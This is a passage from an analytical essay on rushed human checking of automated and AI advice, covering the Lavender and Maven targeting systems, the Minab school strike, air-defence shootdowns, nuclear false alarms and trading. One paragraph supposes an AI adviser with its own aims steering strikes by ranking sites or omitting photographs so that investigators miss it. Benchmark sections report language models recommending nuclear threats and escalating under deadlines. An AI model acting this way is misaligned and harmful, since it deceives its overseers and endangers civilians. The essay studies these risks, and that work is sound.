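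These officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its list without checking the reasons for each choice. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before approving an attack, mostly checking that the target was a man. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said the army often attacked these men at home, and at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant.

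The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant, but they may be compatible on how its output was checked. The military was describing what its rules require of analysts, and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. The agreement among the six officers is worth taking seriously, but they were anonymous and can't speak for every unit. A log of how long each approval took would largely settle the matter, but the Israeli military hasn't published one. At Cigna, internal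 records of that kind showed the 1.2 seconds per denial.

If the officers are right, the 20-second check could catch only one sort of mistake. The armed groups have very few women, so a woman's voice meant the system was wrong. Hearing a man's voice couldn't reveal that he only shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. The sources mentioned both of these errors, and said the system also picked out police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list weren't militants. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked.

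A 90% hit rate is far better than that of the sepsis software, whose alerts are mostly false. But bombing the wrong family's home does far more harm than giving a patient needless antibiotics, so AI targeting advice needs much better checking even though it is more accurate.

The army could have spent more than 20 seconds checking each name. At that rate, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. A man asleep at home would often still have been there the next night, and the officers described superiors who kept demanding more targets. The checks were apparently short because the list was long and commanders wanted results.

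### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israel opened their war on Iran with a much larger volume of strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which reports the findings of a Bloomberg investigation. By 11 March, Central Command's count had reached 5,500 targets, and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though people had longer for each decision because many worked at once and analysts had prepared much of the list beforehand. Still, somebody needed to have checked about a thousand records before the first morning.

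Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. The current system, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one program. Planners can build a strike by clicking and dragging, which Albergotti says takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and match them with munitions and fuel. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

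Reports differ on how large a role Maven played in choosing targets. According to The Decoder, Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, and that people had put the fixed sites on the list long before. These accounts may be compatible. If Maven moved an old entry to the top of the day's list, one person could say it had suggested the target and another that analysts had chosen it years ago. Planners also did not necessarily accept everything the software proposed, even though the reported numbers are similar, with about 1,000 targets suggested and over 1,000 struck.

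Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But an officer with final authority over 1,000 targets could have verified all of them or none, and Central Command has published nothing that shows even roughly how many were verified. The Decoder mentions a Wall Street Journal report from the first days of the war which warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

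### The school at Minab

On the first day, while lessons were under way, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. President Trump first blamed Iran. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The missile was a Tomahawk, and according to Just Security, no other country in the conflict is known to operate them.

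The death toll is still disputed. The prosecutor in Minab reported 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, a figure the UN's fact-finding mission cited in September, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Amnesty International and the investigative outlet Drop Site News give the same numbers, and Drop Site counts 26 teachers among the dead. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on published lists with names on body bags and caskets, but nobody seems to have explained why the counts of children differ by almost 50.

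The mistake began with an outdated record. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base formed a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The main US database of possible targets still listed the whole site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Central Command officers used that information to set the coordinates for the strike.

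In 2019 at least one analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

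The New York Times reported that targeting officials had also used old satellite pictures, which were taken seven years earlier and didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the playground. Either the pictures were older than reported or the officials failed to recognise what was in them. Albergotti's sources favour the second explanation and speak of "subtle changes". Satellite images from December 2025, two months before the strike, gave clearer evidence of a school. They showed dozens of people playing in the yard, according to CNN reporting cited by the Greek site LiFO.

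On 7 July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that the software for developing targets contained alerts that certain information was years old and needed verifying again. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites without the new verification, including the one that led to the strike on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

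Such a rule lets a senior officer stop and ask for a fresh look. In practice the officer could also clear the alert with a signature, which took far less time than a fresh look. The military had two other chances to catch the error. Reviewers should have looked at the target in the last 48 hours, but it is unclear whether anybody asked for the closer image comparison. It is also unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

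There were also fewer people to raise objections. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites ProPublica's reporting that about 200 people once worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm across the Pentagon, and that the administration cut around 90% of this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. CNN's sources linked the cuts to the strike, but no account shows that one of the missing advisers would have examined this record. Ten people couldn't have reviewed 1,000 targets in detail in a few days, but they might have insisted that sites with alerts come off the list until somebody had checked them.

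### The missing review after the strike

Analysts normally check again after a strike, in a "battle damage assessment". In the first two stages, they establish what the weapon hit. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN on 16 July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages were complete within a week but nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

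A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying an independent investigation had to replace the third stage and the two couldn't run at the same time. But one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April. The official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. Another source had told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake happened.

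The delay had practical consequences for commanders who were still attacking Iran. Investigators' interviews with the people involved in the strike could have helped others avoid the same error, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see them. If a thousand other records had the same fault, the officers who relied on them were among the last to find out. Cohen's sources suspect that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. The suspicion is plausible, though the sources don't know the leaders' reasons.

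In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. A late November article in Báo Gia Lai still says only that the US is investigating, and adds that Iran is pursuing legal cases in the US and four European countries. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, all accounts of what caused the strike depend on leaks.

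### Who set the deadline

The US and Israel chose when to start the war with Iran. CNN's sources said that Trump ordered the attack before analysts had updated thousands of target records. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, which summarised the CNN report, senior Pentagon officials also pressed Central Command to supply targets quickly before and during the war. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the urgency of the order left less time to finalise targets.

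An analyst at Central Command on 27 February faced a deadline as firm as the one-hour limit for treating septic shock, but the attacker had set it and more senior people could have moved it. They may have had reasons not to. An attacker who waits can lose surprise, and Iran could have used the time to disperse its launchers and aircraft. Those reasons apply less strongly to a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade. The base beside the school may have had boats or weapons that commanders wanted to destroy early, but no account describes them weighing this against the age of the record.

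*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until last. This was a sensible order, but working by urgency, as the Vista system did for NASA's controllers, is safe only if nobody acts on an item before it has been checked. Here commanders attacked the unchecked sites on the same day as the checked ones.

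If an analyst can compare a record with a recent satellite image and a public map in ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. If a proper re-verification takes five hours per target, the same list needs 100 analysts for a little over a week. Both times are assumptions rather than Pentagon figures, and the true one probably lies between them. For this site, the quick check might have been enough. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

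Commanders could also have left sites with alerts off the first day's list, which would have needed no extra analysts. Suppose that one stale record in 1,000 hides a crowded school, and that striking the school kills 150 people. Striking all 1,000 sites without checking would then kill 150 people on average. To justify that, a commander would have to believe that delaying those strikes by a few days would cause even more deaths. That is possible in a war, but someone should have had to argue it, and citing "expediency" doesn't show it.

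Under the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch explains them, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Amnesty International holds that the US failed to take "all feasible precautions". A defender of the strike could reply that little was feasible in the hours available, but it seems more reasonable to ask what would have been feasible on a schedule that the attacker was free to choose. Otherwise an attacker could reduce its duty by hurrying, and the rule can't be meant to allow that.

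### Old data, haste or AI

Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame. Analysts had overlooked changes in the images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the present human-led process. Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, later listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, haste and cuts to civilian protection.

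Bloomberg had more sources, and they spoke after the internal inquiry was mostly complete, so their account of what happened inside Central Command deserves more weight. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before CNN's report on the alerts. But the later reports don't specify what form the over-reliance took. A reviewer may have seen the site in Maven, assumed the system had already confirmed it and moved on, which would be automation bias. Or commanders may have counted on Maven to produce a list faster than anyone could check it. The New Indian Express notes that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

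This kind of disaster can happen without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that the databases used to protect such buildings didn't have the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the attack went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, where a warning also failed to prevent the strike.

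Albergotti's military experts say the school would have come off the list if its record had been correct. With more time, analysts might have reached the fixed sites, though the record had already gone uncorrected for years when nobody was rushing. Without Maven, the school would still have been on the list, but Central Command would probably have struck fewer sites on the first day, and someone might have checked this one before it was hit. The error depended on the old record, and it went unnoticed because of the hurry, which AI probably made possible. That is a weaker charge than "AI bombed a school", but it matters more for the next war, because a faster system will send more outdated records to commanders who have less time to check them.

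Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. The shortage of qualified checkers that Catalini and colleagues expect AI to cause had already begun in targeting before AI arrived.

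### What an aligned AI could have changed

Even if every AI system in Central Command had fully shared its users' goals, including not killing children, a system with only the official database to work from would still have mistakenly listed the school as a naval base.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would probably have worked at Minab. The alerts that commanders passed over apparently showed only that information was old. Thousands of records were out of date, so a commander who obeyed every alert would have lost much of the target list, and any single alert was very unlikely to concern a school. A message that the address appeared to be a school, with a picture of children in the yard, would have been much harder to dismiss.

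The same system could raise the danger elsewhere. Some schools and clinics are not on any public map, and a commander who trusted the search might take an empty result as proof that a site was clear. Shanahan warns of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". And if the software made each check five times faster while the demand for targets rose tenfold, reviewers would have half the time they need for each one.

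Commanders would also have had to want an honest answer. An adviser under pressure to deliver 1,000 targets by Saturday morning could have replied that it couldn't vouch for several hundred of them. CNN's sources say the software was already displaying a similar message.

An AI adviser with aims of its own could exploit the missing check. If it wanted a particular site destroyed, it could rank the site highly or leave a recent photograph out of its summary, without making a false statement. Investigators would later find an out-of-date record and a rushed approval, and would have little reason to look further. Nothing in the reporting suggests this happened at Minab, where the cause lay in a database much older than the AI. But an inquiry could tell manipulation from error only if the military had recorded what the system showed commanders and what it left out.

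## Air defence, nuclear warning and diplomatic crises

The commanders who attacked Iran in February could have moved their deadline, but a crew defending a ship or an airfield can't, because the attacker chooses when to strike and the missile's speed determines how long the crew has to respond. Crews still choose how to use those minutes, and official inquiries into air-defence disasters have recorded, almost to the second, how some crews used them.

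### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner crossing the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) puts seven minutes and five seconds between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The ship's commander, Captain Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide, after the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action.

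Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly tracked a plane climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and sending a transponder code that airliners use. But the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. Another man then reported several times that the plane was losing height, although his console showed it climbing. Investigators who consulted a Navy medical team concluded that stress may have led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment".

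Checking the altitude would have taken a second or two. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct figure on his own console, but he passed on what he had heard. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't display altitude. No fighter was in position to make a slower, visual check. The ship called the airliner repeatedly on emergency frequencies, but its pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't listening.

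Senior officers disagreed about whether a glance at the console would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that fact alone would probably not have settled the matter, because a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He made similar points about the military code and the aircraft's position in the corridor. Each point is fair on its own, but together the mistakes made up much of the case that this was an F-14. Crowe's stronger argument is that the crew had to treat any unidentified aircraft as hostile until something showed otherwise. Under that rule, a check helps only if it can clear the aircraft in time, and seeing a steady climb might not have been enough to clear it.

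Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited nearly two minutes, until the plane was about nine miles away. Nobody used that time to read its altitude. The crew's mistake was the reverse of automation bias, because they believed each other over a computer that was right.

### Patriot and the trusted computer

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews trusted incorrect information from its computer. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the computer's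 classification of the Tornado and its destruction.

The screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world rather than only those Iraq had, and a descending Tornado met them. The crew checked by sending an electronic identification request. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The battery could have tried an unencrypted request, but nobody had loaded the codes.

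The crew's best remaining check was to wait, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could also have asked other units what they saw, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had also learned in training to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

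Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and many friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which allied aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. If a system mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings will be wrong. A crew told only the error rate per flight will trust those warnings far too much.

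After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Less than two weeks later, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember that his order would let the launchers fire without a second look.

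An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

Firing without a full check can still be the right policy. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four for another, and estimate that a missed missile could kill thousands, while wrongly destroying an aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being real. This reasoning suits a missile heading for a city or a troop camp, but it is much weaker for the Tornado, which appeared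 to threaten only the battery.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army's own briefing that year recommended manual operation. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. He also accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires automation. A general described the job of supervising it to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks the Army put too little into training people to do it.

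### The minutes before a nuclear launch

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. The policy exists because an enemy knows where fixed silos are and could destroy the missiles in them before they launch.

A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The procedures for responding are secret, but suppose officers need five minutes to detect and assess the launch, five to reach the president and explain the options, and ten to send and carry out an order, including time for the US missiles to get clear. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide. If a submarine near the coast fires a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the president has no time, because the other steps take longer than the flight. Robert Gates, who served as CIA director and defense secretary, wrote that President Carter's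 national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes after a Soviet launch.

Brzezinski nearly had to use them. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, his military assistant phoned to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, according to Gates's account, quoted by Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before waking the president. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before he meant to phone Carter, a third call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. (Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call about 2,200 missiles to June 1980 instead.)

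Officers on duty in 1979 had good reason to believe the warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display showed a plausible full-scale attack, and that it didn't look like a local fault because the same picture appeared at more than one command centre. A computer test had apparently put a simulated attack into the live system. Officers checked the warning against what the satellites and radars were detecting. This worked because the sensor data reached them by a route the test hadn't contaminated, and because they could make the comparison within minutes, when the supposed missiles were still far away.

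In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms. On 3 June, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified files, screens jumped from two incoming missiles to none and then to 200, a pattern no real attack would produce. Officers again compared the displays with the sensors. Three days later, the computers generated almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers contained the second alarm without calling the conference that assesses missile threats. Some bomber crews had already started their engines.

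Getting bombers ready was a useful precaution because people could reverse it. Bombers can take off and turn back, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Commanders could therefore protect some of their forces while others checked the warning. Time reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter automated warnings would sometimes mislead, but nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows that he relied on "human safeguards" to prevent such a step. Brown was reassuring the president about a system he ran, but the events of June 1980 support him.

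The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he hadn't been sure. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but at first that proved little, because any missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov had made a good guess, which was confirmed only when the radars continued to find nothing. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. There was time to wait for the radars because the supposed missiles needed half an hour to arrive, and because Petrov didn't start the next stage of the procedure.

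On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise off Norway on a path that a missile from a US submarine could have taken. Norway had launched it to study the northern lights and had told Russia in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The Russians checked the warning by tracking the rocket for several minutes, until it was clearly heading away from Russia. They had reason to wait because there was only one rocket and relations with Washington were fairly good. Analysts still dispute how close Russia came to responding.

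These checks all worked, but if one had failed and caused a nuclear war, few people would have been left to study it. The record is therefore weak evidence that the next check will work. It does show that the successful checks depended on a second source of information and someone willing to spend several minutes on it.

### How AI could change the minutes

AI could give people more time to decide. If software cut the assessment of a launch from five minutes to one, the president in the example would have 14 minutes instead of ten. On the Vincennes, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a dive and the decision to fire. In that time, a program that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar data could have flagged the contradiction. Crowe recommended a simpler aid, a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

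The minutes AI saves might not go to the person deciding. Planners could use them to offer more options, or to keep silo missiles useful against a faster attack. If one country's AI gets better at finding a rival's mobile missiles, the rival has reason to fear losing them and to plan on firing sooner. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because the systems reduce human control, which would give governments a reason to remove their own checks.

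AI could also weaken the check that worked in 1979, when officers could compare the display with the sensors because the two were partly separate. If one AI system reads all the sensors and writes a single summary for the president, a fault or deliberate omission in that summary affects everything the president sees. Keeping one sensor feed that reaches people without passing through the AI would protect against both.

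Two fast systems could also escalate a crisis before any leader understood it. Suppose one country's system classifies a rival's radar activity as preparation for an attack and disperses missile launchers. The rival's system classifies the dispersal as a threat and puts its bombers on alert, and the first system responds to that. If each step takes a minute and leaders need half an hour to gather, the systems will have taken 30 steps by the time the leaders meet. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can halt both sides in a military crisis.

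Something slightly similar happened in Iraq. Besides the two aircraft that Patriot shot down, the Defense Science Board describes a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery on its own side because it appeared to be an enemy missile site. That incident ended after one exchange, though, and in most nuclear scenarios people would still have to order each step. Two AI advisers can respond to each other at machine speed only if leaders have let them act, or if officers approve whatever they recommend. The argument is therefore strongest for air defence, missile defence and cyber operations, where some automatic responses already exist, and weakest for launching a nuclear missile.

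### What simulated crises can show

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test, gave eight language models from US and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by specialists, each in several versions, and asked every question five times. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

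For someone who has to decide quickly, the inconsistency matters more. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. A president who asks once can't tell that a second answer might differ. Asking five times takes little time and would expose the disagreement, though five matching answers could all be wrong. The researchers also changed the country facing the decision, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when that country was North Korea. This could be prejudice or a fair prediction of how such a state would act. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show whether such differences are appropriate.

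The language a model is prompted to reason in can affect how often it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The study used a game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

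In February, Payne published 21 simulated crises in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. No model gave in or withdrew, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

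These results are suggestive, but GPT-5.2's 75% is six games out of eight, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways. The deadlines applied to events in the game and didn't shorten the time a model had to reason, and no person was trying to check its advice.

Earlier experiments reached similar conclusions. Jensen and colleagues describe a study by Rivera and others in which most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Payne reports that Lamparth and others found models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in an imagined US–China crisis. Jensen and colleagues describe the same study more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario.

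These experiments don't show how a real leader would use a model's advice. The models mostly played the leader or picked from a fixed list, whereas a president would hear from generals and diplomats and could reject every option. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a scenario as a game. Nobody knows the right answer to an invented crisis, so an experiment can measure how often a model escalates, but not how often escalating is a mistake. The experiments give good reason to distrust a single answer from a model. To estimate the danger of giving such an answer to a rushed leader, researchers would need to run experiments with people and vary both the advice and the time available.

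### Crises that last for days

Many crises aren't decided in minutes. In October 1962, after US aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for nearly a week while his advisers argued. Payne puts their recorded deliberations at 43 hours. Many advisers favoured air strikes at first, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy did not order the retaliation his advisers had planned. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles the next day.

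In a crisis like that, officials would have days to question an AI adviser and check its claims against intelligence and diplomatic reports. But a slow crisis can include decisions that must be made in minutes. The USS Vincennes had been in the Gulf for weeks before its crew had seven minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, and a single shootdown during a tense week could start a war.

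Leaders can also prepare for a crisis in ways that give them more time to decide. A country whose submarines can hide at sea doesn't have to answer a nuclear attack at once, because the submarines can retaliate hours or days later. The president's choice then resembles the engineer's in the server failure. Launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war, while waiting when the warning is real loses the silo missiles but not the submarines. If the first outcome is 100 times as bad as the second, launching makes sense only if the president is more than 99% sure that the attack is real. A president with ten minutes and a computer display should not be that sure.

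This argument holds only if someone survives to give the order. A first strike could kill the president and cut communications with the submarines, so command posts must be able to survive too. According to former Soviet officers, Moscow built a partly automatic system called Perimeter so that a crew in a bunker could order retaliation if its leaders were dead. One argument for it was that leaders who knew retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to fire on a doubtful warning. Perimeter could therefore give them time to check the warning, but it added another machine that could be wrong. Better sensors and AI might also make submarines easier to find in the future, which would put leaders under pressure to fire quickly again.

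Governments can also lower alert levels, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles, so that a launch takes hours and a false alarm can't lead to one within ten minutes. Critics reply that in a crisis both sides might race to put the warheads back, and that whoever finished first could be tempted to strike. They also point out that silo missiles without warheads can't be launched before an attack destroys them. The race is a real danger, but it would take hours or days and each side would probably see the other's preparations, so leaders would have time to talk. Where a country has enough submarines to retaliate, that time seems worth giving up the fastest missiles.

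### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly addressed the problem with promises. By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this for the United States and China in November 2024. The other two are Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which adopted a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

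These are political statements that no inspector can verify. They cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings, assessments and lists of options that come before it, which Jensen and colleagues think language models may shape. Air defence shows how little such wording can require. Hawley writes that Patriot has long operated under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined, and that officials treat it as met when there is "a warm body at the system's control station". A president who approves an AI's recommendation after four minutes, with no other source of information, would also satisfy the promise.

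## Financial markets

On large stock exchanges, nobody approves most individual trades. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of transactions, but trading in shares, futures and currencies is now almost entirely electronic, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Most trading software follows rules people wrote in advance and acts for its owners rather than advising them. It is still relevant to AI advice because trading firms had to decide where to put their checks once nobody could check each decision.

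### A race over millionths of a second

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose one is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, making the share worth £10.02. The market maker wants to withdraw its offer, and other firms want to buy at £10.00 before it does. They all see and understand the news at the same moment, so the firm whose message reaches the exchange first wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage. A firm that waited for a person to check each trade would lose these races.

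Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Those messages show who lost each race because they include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

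The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five lost money, comparing the price paid with the market price a second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Market makers recover their losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, which costs other investors about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. This figure is rough because it extends results from one exchange to all of them. Electronic trading has also made investing cheaper overall, so most investors have gained from removing people from these decisions.

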